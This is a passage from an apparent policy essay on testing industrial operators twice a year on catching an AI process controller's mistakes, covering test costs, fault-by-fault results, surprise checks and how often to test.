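The owner should face a consequence too. At least one person on every shift should have passed both parts. If no one has, the owner would have to bring in a qualified operator from another shift or shut the column down in a planned way before the last qualified person went home. Switching the AI off instead could make matters worse, since it would leave the column to people who may have just shown that they can't run it. Returning to advisory mode wouldn't help people who can't recognise bad advice. The prospect of lost production would give the owner a reason to pay for training in years when the AI works perfectly.

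The owner should also total the results for each fault. If 17 of 20 operators miss the same frozen sensor, installing a second sensor or changing the display is probably a better remedy than retraining all 17. The vendor should see these results too.

The two parts of the test take seven hours. Testing 20 operators twice a year would take 280 hours, not counting the examiners' time or any retraining. That is half of the 560 hours a year that the AI at Yokkaichi was expected to save, though the owner would still save steam. A vendor that trained its AI on a simulator could use the same simulator for the test. A waterworks with three operators probably doesn't have one and might have to share with its neighbours.

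Passing the test shows only that operators can catch the AI's mistakes when they are looking for them. A plant owner could find out whether they also check without warning by adding an AI mistake to a simulator session on another subject.

Nobody has shown that scores on a test like this predict how operators handle a real upset. Owners could check by pooling their results and comparing each operator's latest score with how that operator handled the next real upset. The six-month interval is also a guess, since the experiments on skill decay don't show how much skill an experienced operator loses in that time. If nearly everyone passed easily for two years, the regulator could extend the interval to a year. If scores fell between tests, operators would need more practice, not just more frequent tests.
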